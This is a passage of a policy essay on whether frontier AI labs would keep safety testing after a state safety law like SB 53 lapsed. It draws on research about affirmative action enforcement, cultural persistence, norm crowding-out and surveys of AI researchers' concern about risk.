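Enforcement had already weakened once, under President Reagan. The Labor Department's compliance office lost half its staff, and its reviews of contractors became more frequent but quicker and less demanding. *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2006) reports that the number of workers receiving back pay fell from 4,336 in 1980 to 499 in 1986. The government barred thirteen companies from federal contracts between 1977 and 1980, but only four in the following five years. The order stayed in force, so the regulation was lifted only in the sense that the government partly stopped enforcing it.

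Many firms nevertheless kept their affirmative action programmes. Kelly and Dobbin (1998), in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, attribute this to the specialists whom firms had hired in the 1970s, when enforcement was strong and nobody was sure what the law required. By the time enforcement weakened, these specialists had become a group inside the firm with its own reasons to defend the programmes. They began to justify the same practices as efficient management, under the name of diversity.

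*The Civil Rights Revolution at Work* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2021) reports that the number of personnel experts in the United States grew tenfold between 1960 and 2000, while the labour force grew threefold. These specialists had more to gain than company lawyers from predicting what courts would accept. In the related area of wrongful dismissal law, they exaggerated both the risk of lawsuits and the protection their own remedies offered. Their predictions then came true because judges and regulators assessed firms by whether they kept up with their peers, so any firm that dropped a practice once it was common took a legal risk.

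Such staff may also affect what a firm does in public. In 2022, when the Supreme Court was considering affirmative action in college admissions, 46 Fortune 500 companies publicly supported it. Researchers writing in Gettysburg Connection found that companies with more prominent diversity professionals were significantly more likely to sign a brief to the court. Companies that already cared about the issue probably hired more prominent people, so the staff may not have caused the support.

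### Inspections and lawsuits

Some kinds of enforcement seem to have more lasting effects than others. Kalev and Dobbin studied 814 workplaces from 1971 to 2002, using federal staffing reports and a survey of each workplace's history. They compared lawsuits with compliance reviews, in which federal officials examined an employer's recruitment, hiring and promotion and asked for changes. The table shows how a workplace's first review or first lawsuit affected the odds that a manager there belonged to each group (the chance that a manager did, divided by the chance that they didn't). Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

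| First event | Group | Effect in 1971–80 | Effect in 1981–92 | Effect in 1993–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review in 1971–80 | White women | +29%* | +33%* | +37%* |
| | Black women | +11% | +19%* | +30%* |
| | Black men | +25%* | +26%* | +24%* |
| Review in 1981–92 | White women | – | +13%* | +5% |
| | Black women | – | −2% | 0% |
| | Black men | – | +6%* | +2% |
| Lawsuit in 1981–92 | White women | – | +14%* | +6%* |
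| | Black women | – | +1% | −7%* |
| | Black men | – | +1% | −11%* |

In the median workplace, where white women held 15% of management jobs, a first review in the 1970s raised their share by about 4 percentage points, and one in the 1980s raised it by about 1. First lawsuits in the 1970s had no significant effect on any group, but each additional lawsuit raised all three groups' odds of being in management by about 2%.

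Kalev and Dobbin conclude that the early reviews changed firms' routines, which then continued on their own, whereas a lawsuit gives a firm an incentive to comply that fades unless someone sues again. This explanation fits the pattern well, but officials didn't choose which workplaces to review at random, and the 1970s reviews carried a greater threat of sanctions. The lawsuits also differed from the reviews in content, since by the 1980s many concerned dismissals rather than hiring, which may have made some employers warier of recruiting people who might later sue.

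The number of reviews officials carry out can be a poor guide to how well enforcement works. They carried out more reviews in the 1980s than before, but the effects were small and had faded by the 1990s.

### When only the paperwork survives

A programme that survives because it protects jobs or reassures judges may not need to achieve anything. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many procedures because doing so makes them look legitimate. Applicants, managers and government agencies trust a firm that has an equal opportunity programme, even a purely ceremonial one. Decoupling means keeping a formal policy on paper while daily work goes on without it. Lauren Edelman extended the argument to law. Civil rights statutes didn't define compliance, so firms created visible offices and policies to show good faith, and judges came to accept these as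 evidence of fair treatment.

On this view, the practices most likely to last are those that require the least change from the organisation. Dobbin and Kalev give the example of sexual harassment complaint procedures, which spread almost everywhere because a firm can copy one from a website and carry on as before. Workplace childcare, which is expensive, never became common, but tax-free expense accounts for childcare, a cheaper alternative run by personnel departments, spread widely.

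Public pressure can also change appearances more than practices. Shi and Watts, in *The Limited Corporate Response to DEI Controversies*, found that firms that had faced public controversy over diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) then increased the diversity of their hiring by only 0.8 percentage points, mostly in junior and peripheral jobs. More employees from the groups whose hiring had risen also left, so the makeup of the overall workforce hardly changed.

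Decoupling is a serious objection to the story of the 1980s specialists, because it doesn't show whether the surviving programmes worked. It is a weaker objection to the studies of contractors, police departments and compliance reviews, which counted employees or managers instead of policies. Even plans that existed mainly on paper may have had some value. Contractors in the 1970s rarely met the hiring goals they set themselves, but Jonathan Leonard, whom Miller cites, found that those with higher goals made larger gains.

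A lab could decouple its safety framework in the same way, by leaving the document on its website while giving testers less time and ignoring what they find. To find out whether the practice had survived, an outsider would have to ask how many days testers get with each model before release and how often their results have delayed a release.

### After the revocation of January 2025

President Trump revoked the contractor order on 21 January 2025, the day after revoking Biden's order on AI. His new order required the compliance office to immediately stop holding contractors responsible for affirmative action, and barred it from "allowing or encouraging" them to balance their workforces by race or sex. Contractors had 90 days to wind down their programmes, according to Fisher Phillips' *Trump Administration Asks Federal Contractors to Share Affirmative Action Wind Down Efforts*.

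The government then began to treat the old practice as suspect. In June, Catherine Eschbach, the head of the compliance office, invited contractors to describe how they had ended the plans the office used to require (Bloomberg Government, *DOL Wants to Hear How Federal Contractors Cut Affirmative Action*, 2025). Replying was voluntary, but Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Weigh Risks of DOL's Affirmative Action Ask* (2025) described firms as facing risks whether they refused or disclosed. The law firm Littler objected to Eschbach's view that many contractors had discriminated, but still advised any that had not formally wound down their programmes to do so.

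The clearest figures on what companies did afterwards are about disclosure. The first two rows of the table come from research by the law firm Orrick, published in *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). The figures on women directors come from Axios' *How many women on the board?* (2025), and those on board oversight come from HR Dive.

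| S&P 500 companies that | 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| mention diversity in their annual report | 97% | 55% (early 2026) |
| use "DEI" or similar terms there | 90% | 8% (early 2026) |
| disclose how many women sit on their board | 91% | 60% (2025) |
| disclose that a board committee oversees DEI | 72% | 79% (2025) |

Companies dropped the vocabulary of DEI much faster than DEI itself. The Conference Board's *DEI in Transition*, a study of the 100 largest public companies, found that a third had dropped the word "equity" from their 2025 reports. Fewer companies went beyond wording, though HR Dive reports that 21% of the S&P 500 reduced or removed their diversity metrics and targets that year. Board oversight of DEI rose, which might mean that companies were quietly continuing the work, or that directors had begun to see it as a legal risk. *DEI Isn't Dead* (Hill, 2026) describes a survey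 in which 80% of US organisations said they remained committed to workplace inclusion, but organisations can say this without acting on it.

These numbers can't be used to calculate a persistence share. The contractor order never required companies to discuss diversity in their annual reports, and not every S&P 500 company was a contractor. In December 2024, a federal appeals court had also struck down Nasdaq's rule on disclosing board diversity, which may explain part of the fall in board figures. The affirmative action studies measured whom firms employed, and comparable figures for the period since the revocation would be needed to tell whether hiring has changed.

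Some compliance practices have outlasted the order because other duties depend on them. The Labor Department's final rule removing the order's regulations took effect only on 26 October 2026. Wacker, Sullivan and colleagues warn in *Federal Contractors Gain Some Compliance Relief as DOL Eliminates EO 11246 Regulations* that the rule doesn't automatically remove the order's language from existing contracts. Separate laws on veterans and disabled workers, along with state rules, may require some of the same records, so the lawyers advise contractors to check each contract and law before ending any practice. In *New Report Urges for the Codification and Expansion of EO 11246*, DCI Consulting urges contractors to prepare for the next change in a long cycle of expansion and retreat. The firm sells compliance advice, so it benefits if contractors keep their programmes.

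In the 1980s the government still reviewed contractors but asked less of them and punished them less often, and a firm that liked its programme could generally keep it. Since 2025, a firm that keeps its programme has had to worry about investigation, so fear of liability, which once protected the practice, now gives firms a reason to drop it. The specialists' old tactic of renaming the work is also less useful when officials are looking for it under any name. The collapse in disclosure is therefore a poor guide to what labs would do if a safety law merely lapsed, but a better guide to what they might do if a government came to regard safety testing as a violation of its policies.

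Federal policy on AI testing has so far been closer to the 1980s pattern, because the White House opposes compulsory tests but supports some voluntary ones. A lab that keeps testing has no reason to hide it from the government.

### What could hold up a lab's safety team

Labs have weaker forms of some of the supports that kept affirmative action going. Their test software is less durable than contractors' hiring methods, because each generation of models needs new tests, while choosing a good accountant is much the same task from year to year. By the earlier calculation, the lab therefore pays the starting cost again with each generation, and each time it has to decide whether the tests are worth it.

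Safety researchers are an obvious group to defend safety practices, but many of them joined the labs before there was any law to comply with. A law adds staff who maintain the published framework, file incident reports and deal with auditors. These staff would be the most likely to defend disclosure, which has little else to sustain it. Frontier labs are too few to support a profession as large as personnel management, but auditors could become an outside constituency once Illinois starts requiring annual audits in 2028. They would have good reason to argue for keeping audits, though less for making them strict.

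A safety team could also copy the personnel specialists and present its work as good business. Testing makes products more reliable and reassures customers, and a team that makes this argument will find it easier to keep its budget after a repeal. But its work may then change to fit the argument. A team that justifies itself by customer satisfaction will be pressed to look for faults customers notice, such as wrong answers, and to spend less on testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The practice that the law was meant to protect could disappear even if the team kept all its staff.

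Whether a contract or insurance policy keeps a lab testing after a repeal depends on its wording. If a hospital's contract with a lab only requires "compliance with applicable law", the duty to test ends when the law does. A contract that names the tests and entitles the hospital to see the results binds the lab until the contract expires. The same goes for an insurance policy that makes cover depend on particular tests. Customers who want testing to survive a repeal could therefore write it into their contracts while the law is still in force and the lab has to test anyway.

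Fear of negligence suits might stop a single lab from dropping a test that its competitors still ran. But if courts compared labs with their peers, as they did with employers, that fear would shrink once all the labs dropped the test together.

If the evidence on compliance reviews and lawsuits carries over to AI labs, a state that expects Congress to override its safety law in a few years would do better to spend its money early on a few demanding inspections than to save it for pursuing penalties later. California relies on its attorney general to bring cases under SB 53, which is closer to the lawsuits that had to be repeated to have much effect. An official who regularly examined how a lab tests its models and asked for changes would be closer to the reviews of the 1970s. The audits in Illinois may fall short of that because the labs will choose and pay the auditors.

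## What centuries of cultural persistence can and cannot show

The affirmative action studies followed employers for up to three decades. Economists have also looked for the effects of institutions over much longer periods, by asking whether people whose ancestors lived under a particular state or empire still behave differently today. If they do, a rule can shape conduct long after everyone who enforced it has died. Two of these studies are about respect for rules and the people who enforce them, and their findings seem at first to contradict each other.

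### A kingdom and an empire

A region that once had good courts may be orderly today for other reasons. Law-abiding people may have built the courts, or wealth from fertile land may have supported both the courts and the order. Economists try to rule out such explanations by studying old borders. People who live a few miles apart on either side of a vanished border now share a climate, a market and a national government, so a sudden difference at the line probably comes from the institutions that used to end there. The method works only if the border's position was largely accidental, nothing else changes at the same line, and people haven't sorted themselves by moving across it.

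*The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (Lowes, Nunn and colleagues, 2017) applied this reasoning to the Kuba Kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. An outsider named Shyaam founded the kingdom in the early 17th century by uniting villages and small chieftaincies. It developed taxes, a police force, an unwritten constitution, and courts with juries and several levels of appeal, and it grew until it reached the surrounding rivers. The Lele lived across one of these rivers, the Kasai. They had migrated to the area with the kingdom's core peoples about two centuries before its founding, but they never had a state. The anthropologist Mary Douglas, who lived with the Lele, found nobody in their villages who could give an order and expect others to obey it.

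In 2013 and 2014, the researchers tested 499 people, 80 of them Kuba, in Kananga, a city outside the old kingdom. Since everyone tested lived in the same city under the same police, differences between them were more likely to come from upbringing than from their surroundings.

In the main task, each participant sat alone in a tent with thirty banknotes, worth two or three days' wages in total, and a die with three black and three white sides. Before each roll, the participant silently decided which colour stood for "me" and which for another party, such as a fellow citizen or the provincial government. A note then went into the envelope of the party whose colour came up. Nobody could catch an individual cheat, because only the participant knew which colour stood for whom, but an honest group would have given away about half the notes. Participants gave away a third. The Kuba kept about 21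 of the 30 notes, and everyone else kept about 20.

In the other task, participants divided ten notes between themselves and a stranger, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Participants could be sure of keeping a few notes by pocketing them before sealing the envelopes. Of the Kuba, 10% did this at least once, compared with 3.8% of the others. The table shows how the Kuba differed from each comparison group, adjusted for age, sex and year of survey. The last column is based on a survey question about which qualities children should learn at home.

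| Comparison | People | Francs given away in the dice task (of 3,000) | Francs missing in the other task | Share of four rule-related qualities thought important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuba and everyone else | 499 | 88 fewer | 58 more | 7.8 points lower |
| Core Kuba peoples and Lele | 105 | 165 fewer | 140 more | 15.9 points lower |
| Bushong (the kingdom's central people) and Lele | 82 | 210 fewer | 151 more | 16.5 points lower |

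These differences are statistically significant but small compared with how much both groups cheated. Kuba ancestry alone explains only about 1% of the variation between individuals in the dice task, and the 10% who stole amounted to eight people.

Lowes and colleagues explain the result with a model by the economist Guido Tabellini, in which parents can put effort into teaching their children to dislike cheating. Parents in the model care about what their children do, not why they do it. If the state makes badly brought-up children behave as well as the others, parents gain nothing from this teaching and do less of it. Crowding out can therefore happen over generations without any individual's motives weakening. The survey answers are consistent with this explanation, since Kuba respondents put less weight on qualities such as obedience and responsibility but not significantly less on imagination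 or independence.

Life in the Kuba kingdom was more orderly than among the Lele, with fewer quarrels and less violence, yet descendants of the kingdom's subjects cheat more than the Lele's when nobody can check. If the Lele show how the Kuba would have behaved without a state, the persistence share is below zero. Nobody can calculate its size, because there are no dice-task results from the 18th century.

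The Habsburg Empire seems to have left the opposite legacy. It collapsed in 1918, and its former border now runs through several Eastern European countries, including Romania and Ukraine, where both sides have had the same formal institutions for about a century. Becker, Boeckh and colleagues (2011), in *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!*, compared people living within a narrow band around that border. Those on the formerly Habsburg side trust the courts and police more, and there is less corruption in both. The economists argue that the empire's local and well-respected administration taught citizens to trust public services. They also shifted the border on the map to check whether differences appeared where no border had ever been. This and their other checks supported a genuine Habsburg effect.

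### How both findings could be true

The Kananga study measured whether people are honest when no one can catch them, while the Habsburg border study measured whether people trust officials and whether the officials deserve that trust. A single population could show both results, because parents who trust the police to deal with cheats have less reason to teach honesty themselves.

The comparison groups also differ. The Lele had no state, whereas the people across the Habsburg border lived under other empires. The Congolese study therefore compares enforcement with no enforcement, while the European one compares respected enforcement with a worse kind. A good administration might well leave a better legacy than a bad one even if having any administration reduces people's private honesty.

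Another difference is that courts and police kept operating in the formerly Habsburg areas under new governments. Citizens who expect clerks to be honest don't offer bribes, which keeps clerks honest, so each side's behaviour can sustain the other's. The Kuba in Kananga were far from the kingdom's courts and alone in a tent. If this is the explanation, good conduct lasts when the institutions people deal with are still operating.

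A less convincing explanation is that subjects saw the Habsburg administration as legitimate but not the Kuba one. The Bushong were the people most likely to accept the Kuba kingdom's authority, since they lived at its heart and held a disproportionate share of its offices. Yet their gap with the Lele is the largest in the table.

A safety law could leave a lab with both a stronger safety team and less vigilant researchers. If the law made the team competent and well staffed, researchers might trust it and so stop looking hard at odd results themselves. After a repeal, the lab would still handle safety well as long as the team survived, but it would do worse than before the law if an executive closed the team.

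### Diplomats who could ignore parking tickets

The Kuba and Habsburg studies look for norms long after the enforcers have gone. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) instead compares people from many countries who faced the same rule without a penalty. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York leave parking tickets unpaid. Diplomats from countries that rank as more corrupt ran up significantly more unpaid tickets. Kuwait's diplomats averaged roughly 250 each a year, while Norway's and Sweden's had none. They all parked under the same rules, so the difference must have come with them from home, or from how their governments chose and supervised them.

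In late 2002, New York City gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic plates, and unpaid parking violations fell by almost 98%. The diplomats' upbringing had not changed. The modest penalty produced a drop that five years of good examples from Scandinavian diplomats had not.

The parking case offers only indirect evidence about lifting a rule, because enforcement began rather than ended. Under the penalty, ticket counts could hardly have distinguished the scrupulous delegations from the others. If the city had given up its new power a year later, the old differences would probably have returned, at least among the diplomats who were there before the penalty. Labs that look alike under SB 53 could diverge in the same way after a repeal, and each lab's record from before the law would then predict its conduct better than its record under it. But illegal parking is a small matter that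 involved neither a competitor's advantage nor a risk to anyone's life.

### When copying the previous generation pays

Neither border study explains why some traditions last for centuries and others vanish within a generation. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, give examples of both. Puritans who settled Providence Island, off Nicaragua, in the early 17th century soon abandoned their traditional values for large-scale slavery and privateering. In German towns, hostility to Jews persisted over 600 years, though it persisted less where the economy was more dynamic or more open to trade.

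Their explanation, taken from evolutionary anthropology, is that people follow tradition when the world resembles the one in which the tradition arose. In their model, each generation chooses between two actions, only one of which suits the current environment. The right action has a payoff of β and the wrong one a payoff of −β. Between generations, a shock occurs with probability s, after which either action is equally likely to be the right one. Traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation, with no deduction from their payoff. The others ignore the past and find out which action works now, which reduces their payoff by κ, an amount smaller than β.

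Somebody who finds out always earns β − κ. A traditionalist does well if the chain of copying leads back to a person who found out, with no shock since. If x is the share of traditionalists, adding up the chains of every length gives an expected payoff of

β(1 − x)(1 − s) / (1 − x(1 − s))

This falls as x rises, because traditionalists who mostly copy one another are passing on old information. The population settles where both types do equally well, which is at

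x* = (κ − sβ) / (κ(1 − s))

if s is below κ/β, and at zero otherwise. Beyond that threshold, the past is so unreliable that nobody copies it.

The model also predicts how fast an old practice disappears. Suppose everyone follows a practice that then stops being the right one. Those who find out for themselves drop it at once, and traditionalists drop it only when they happen to copy someone who has. After t generations with no further shock, the share still following it is x* to the power t. In the table, β is 10.

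| Chance of a shock per generation | Traditionalists if finding out costs 4 | Old practice after three generations | Traditionalists if finding out costs 8 | Old practice after three generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 58% | 97% | 92% |
| 30% | 36% | 5% | 89% | 71% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 42% |

To test this, Giuliano and Nunn used tree rings, ice cores and similar records to estimate how much the average temperature where each people's ancestors lived varied across 20-year generations from 500 to 1900. Across 75 countries, people whose ancestors had a less stable climate say that tradition matters less to them. A typical difference in stability (one standard deviation) goes with a difference of 0.2 points in their answers on a six-point scale. Among children of immigrants living in the same American cities, those with ancestors from less stable climates are less likely to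 marry within their group or speak its language at home. Indigenous peoples of the United States and Canada are also less likely to still speak their own languages if their ancestors had a less stable climate.

The American evidence is in dispute. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in a replication also called *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, found several mismatches between the article's description of its methods and its computer code. For example, the analysis of Indigenous languages counted children under five as not speaking one, although the 1990 and 2000 censuses did not collect language data on children that young. After the corrections they could make, the estimated effects were almost always smaller and no longer statistically significant. Giuliano and Nunn (2024), in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, replied that their published tables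 are correct and that their conclusions survive each proposed change. They object especially to dropping everyone outside a metropolitan area, which removes most Indigenous people from the sample, but concede that some of those estimates then weaken a great deal. In the journal version of their replication, Bertoli and colleagues (2026) gave a milder verdict, describing the link between climate and tradition as more nuanced than the original article had claimed.

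### A field that changes within months

The model's logic doesn't depend on climate, so it can be applied to a lab even if the tree-ring evidence is shaky. In a lab, a generation is the time it takes for a team's experienced members to hand over to people they have trained. Suppose that takes two years, a new family of AI models arrives every six months, and each arrival has a 30% chance of being a shock. The chance of at least one shock per generation is then 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. At that rate, nobody copies their predecessors if finding out what works lowers a person's payoff by 4, but about a fifth do if it lowers it by 8.

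On this reasoning, particular tests should not last long. A set of questions that revealed dangerous knowledge in one model may be useless for assessing a model that can search the web and run laboratory software, and recruits would be right not to trust it just because their seniors did. A law that names specific tests would therefore have little effect on practice once it is lifted. The expectation that somebody checks a model for dangerous abilities before release has a better chance of passing from one cohort to the next, because it suits each new model as well as the last, even when testing techniques change.

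How hard it is to find out whether a practice works matters as much as the speed of change. Engineers can learn quickly whether a coding tool works. Learning whether a test for help with biological weapons would catch a real danger takes far more work, and the answer may never come. The model implies that people will keep copying in such cases, which preserves the practice but may also keep an obsolete test in use. Giuliano and Nunn mention a harmless example. Cooks in Latin America traditionally boil maize with limestone or ash, which prevents pellagra, a disease caused by lack of niacin, and they did so long before anyone knew the reason.

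In the model, however, all the payoffs go to the person who acts, so anyone who rethinks a choice ends up doing what is best. But safety tests mostly protect people outside the lab, so a manager who rethinks what benefits the lab may correctly decide to drop a test once the law is gone. Rapid change gives managers more occasions to rethink.

### Whether the patterns are real

Many findings about historical persistence may be statistical accidents. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly, 2019) starts from the fact that neighbouring places resemble each other. Rich towns tend to be near other rich towns, and a medieval town that held heresy trials was probably near others that did. Two unrelated variables that cluster in this way will often correlate by chance, and a researcher who treats each town as an independent piece of evidence will think the match is too good to be a coincidence.

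Kelly measured the problem by generating pairs of unrelated random landscapes and testing them for a connection. Researchers usually judge a result by its t statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which should exceed 2 by chance about one time in twenty. With 200 random sites and correlation that faded out at about a third of the map's width, it exceeded 2 nearly half the time. A result had to reach 5.5 to be as rare as a 2 should be.

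Comparing the two sides of an old border doesn't solve this problem. When Kelly drew a line down the middle of such a map and compared the two sides, half of the random landscapes gave a t statistic above 2. With the real positions of towns along a colonial boundary in Peru, half gave a t statistic above 7.5. Becker and colleagues partly address this by using artificial borders, since a landscape of gentle hills should produce differences at those too.

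Kelly's early tests used a simple version of each study's main result, without most of its control variables, which may have made the studies look weaker than they are. In a later paper of the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) therefore used versions with full controls. They also allowed for broad geographical trends and treated large regions, rather than single towns, as the separate pieces of evidence. Only 2 of 30 well-known studies then remained significant at the usual 5% level. The cross-country result on climate and tradition narrowly missed that level, with a 7% probability of arising by chance if there was no real effect. In *Understanding Persistence*, a separate check of 25 studies, Kelly found that the estimated effects typically fell by more than half after simple allowances for geographical trends.

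A result that fails such a test may still be true. Conley and Kelly themselves conclude that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that we can't tell which from the available data. They also tested only one result from each paper, and other results in the same paper may hold up better. Treating a continent as four or five pieces of evidence makes it hard for even a true effect to pass.

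Neither the Kuba study nor the Habsburg one was among the 30. The Kuba study avoids part of the problem by testing everyone in one city, but its best comparison is still between two peoples, so anything else that happened to only one of them in four centuries could explain the gap. Kelly also warns against using borders that follow natural features, and the kingdom's border follows rivers. Lowes and colleagues found the land on the two sides about equally suitable for maize and cassava, which helps, but the rivers could have separated the two sides in other ways.

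For AI regulation, this research is most useful for suggesting mechanisms. Its findings make it plausible that enforcement can lead people to teach norms less and that respected institutions can outlive their founders, but they give no usable estimate of how large either effect would be.

### From villages to labs

Labs pass on norms differently from families. A village raises whoever is born there, but a lab chooses its recruits, and its staff turn over within years. A lab can therefore quickly strengthen a norm by hiring people who already hold it, or quickly lose one by hiring for other qualities, even if no one changes their mind. An executive can also end a practice with an instruction, whereas no one could have told the Kuba or the Lele what to teach their children.

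The lengths of exposure are also hardly comparable, since the Kuba had a state for centuries and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. If Congress overrode it in 2027 and testing collapsed, that would be little evidence of what twenty years of the same law might have done.

Tabellini's mechanism could work faster in a lab than in a village. An experienced engineer who trains a recruit has a reason to explain what a test is for, because a recruit who doesn't understand it may skip it. Once the release tool rejects any model without a test result, the recruit will run the test either way, and a busy engineer can save an hour by leaving out the explanation. After two or three years, a team might consist largely of people who have never heard why the test exists. Researchers could check for this while a law is still in force by asking engineers who joined before and after it took effect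 what a given test is meant to catch.

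## Researchers' own concern for safety, and who joins and leaves

A law can crowd out only the concern for safety that researchers already have, so the harm it could do depends on how many researchers at a lab cared about safety before the law. A lab can also lose that concern even if no one stops caring, if worried staff leave and less worried people replace them.

### What researchers say about risk and regulation

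*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Concern was therefore common, but the survey is now three years old and covered AI researchers in general, not just those at frontier labs.

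Support for safety doesn't always extend to laws. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports AI researchers' views on what should be done about AI systems that have feelings or experiences of their own. The table shows the average response to each statement, from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). About 250 researchers responded to each one.

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Average |
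|---|---|
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 0.79 |
| Developers should implement safeguards once such systems exist or soon will | 0.16 |
| Governments should pass regulation now | −0.09 |
| Governments should pass regulation once such systems exist or soon will | −0.10 |
| Governments should ban such systems | −0.91 |
| Governments should never pass any regulation | −1.17 |

Researchers wanted developers to act but were divided about laws. The middle half of the answers on regulating now ran from −1 to 1. These answers were about conscious machines, which are an unusual subject, and the same people might feel differently about testing whether AI can help someone make biological weapons. If they don't, a safety law makes them do something they favour on the orders of an institution they have doubts about. Schmelz's German survey suggests that enforcement reduces goodwill most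 among people who distrust the government.

Good figures on lab staff's concern for safety are scarce. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, but only 9 of the 227 who named a type of employer worked at a frontier company. It also selected participants for their work on AI risk, so it can't show how widespread concern is.

Open letters have a similar problem, because they count only the people who agree. About 400 scientists called for an international AI regulator in October 2026 (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public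 Event* (2026) reports that 70% of American voters polled agreed with the same statement, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Since agreement varies this much between groups, lab staff may not share the signatories' views.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. These statements show strong concern inside a leading lab, including from a senior researcher, but not what share of the staff feel it.

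### Concern under a deadline

A researcher can call safety a priority in a survey without giving anything up or saying which launch she would delay for it. She also answers alone, with no manager waiting for the result.

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and Daniel Batson tested how hurry affected whether 40 students training for the ministry would help a stranger. Each student walked to another building to give a short talk and passed a man slumped in a doorway. Among students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. Whether the talk was about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference. A survey of these students' values would have done little to predict which of them would stop.

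Coxon described similar pressure at the labs, telling Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building, according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

A safety law can help worried staff act on their concern, because an engineer who wants another week of testing can tell her manager that the lab can't legally release the model without it. After a repeal, she has to persuade her manager that the extra testing is worth delaying the launch. Testing could then decline even if staff reported the same level of concern in surveys. To detect this, a survey would have to ask about conduct, such as when respondents last asked for a delay and what happened next.

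### Baum's case for changing what developers want

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argued in *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that policy should pay more attention to developers' motives. He distinguished extrinsic measures, such as regulations, which push developers towards safe designs whether or not they want to build them, from intrinsic measures, which make developers want to build safe designs.

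Baum argues that developers' motives partly determine whether regulation succeeds, because developers choose the designs. Governments can regulate only what they can specify and observe, and a developer who resents a rule may look for ways around it. A developer who wants safe AI needs less monitoring and has a reason to make the rule work as intended. Baum therefore recommends intrinsic measures, either alone or combined with extrinsic ones such as regulation, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018).

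His suggestions include building groups and conferences that openly promote safe AI, and enlisting customers who want it, such as carmakers and the military. He would also stop describing AI development as a race with a winner, since a race that neglects safety may produce a dangerous system no matter who finishes first. He would treat researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things and assure them that attention to safety doesn't threaten their jobs.

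Another suggestion is to have researchers declare publicly that they care about safety, then remind them when they fall short. This relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's stated beliefs. Chris Ann Dickerson and colleagues tested this on swimmers at a university pool in 1992. Swimmers who signed an appeal to save water, and then answered questions about their own wasteful habits, showered for about 220 seconds. Those who did neither took about 300.

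But people can also relieve the discomfort by changing the belief. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, says he did this for years. He fell into "believing what I needed to believe", telling himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. A researcher who acts on her doubts may lose her career, a far greater sacrifice than a swimmer makes by taking a shorter shower. Baum's method is therefore likely to work better for small daily habits than for the decision to build a dangerous model.

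Baum drew mainly on general social psychology and called for research on AI developers. The experiments on crowding out support his warning that outside measures can weaken motives. But incentives strengthened motives in about three in ten of the experiments that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed, so the experiments don't support a general rule that persuasion must come first.

### When good motives were not enough

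OpenAI's early history suggests that researchers' concern for safety may not be enough on its own. The company began as a nonprofit and promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. The 2024 Interconnects essay *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* argues that OpenAI could not keep that promise as investment and competition grew. Fortune (2024) reported that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks), but only about 16 remained by August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, attributed the decline to people "individually giving up".

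According to the essay, such changes happened at the leading labs because the next models cost so much that companies have to look normal to investors, not because their culture changed. If that is right, trying to make researchers care more would not have addressed the cause. That would count against Baum's option of using intrinsic measures alone, but not against combining them with rules.

A rule can also help people stick to what they already want to do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that developers who value a norm may create an incentive for themselves to follow it, and treats incentives as a complement to monitoring and regulation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) reaches a similar view using a mathematical model of a race between developers. In the model, punishing every risk-taker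 sometimes made society worse off, because some risks were worth taking. Letting developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and punishing only those who broke it, produced good outcomes in every short race the model covered.

California's SB 53 partly resembles that scheme because each lab writes its own framework and is legally bound to follow it, though a large lab can't decline to write one. If the law were lifted, the labs' promises would remain, but there would be no penalty for breaking them. The model's good results depended on that penalty, so they give no reason to expect labs to keep their promises afterwards.

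### How a norm can change when nobody's mind does

Baum's measures aim to change people who already work in AI, but a lab can also change by replacing them. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 in search of a more cautious employer, then left the industry, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). A few hundred moves like his first could make a lab's safety norm much weaker or stronger, even if nobody changed their mind.

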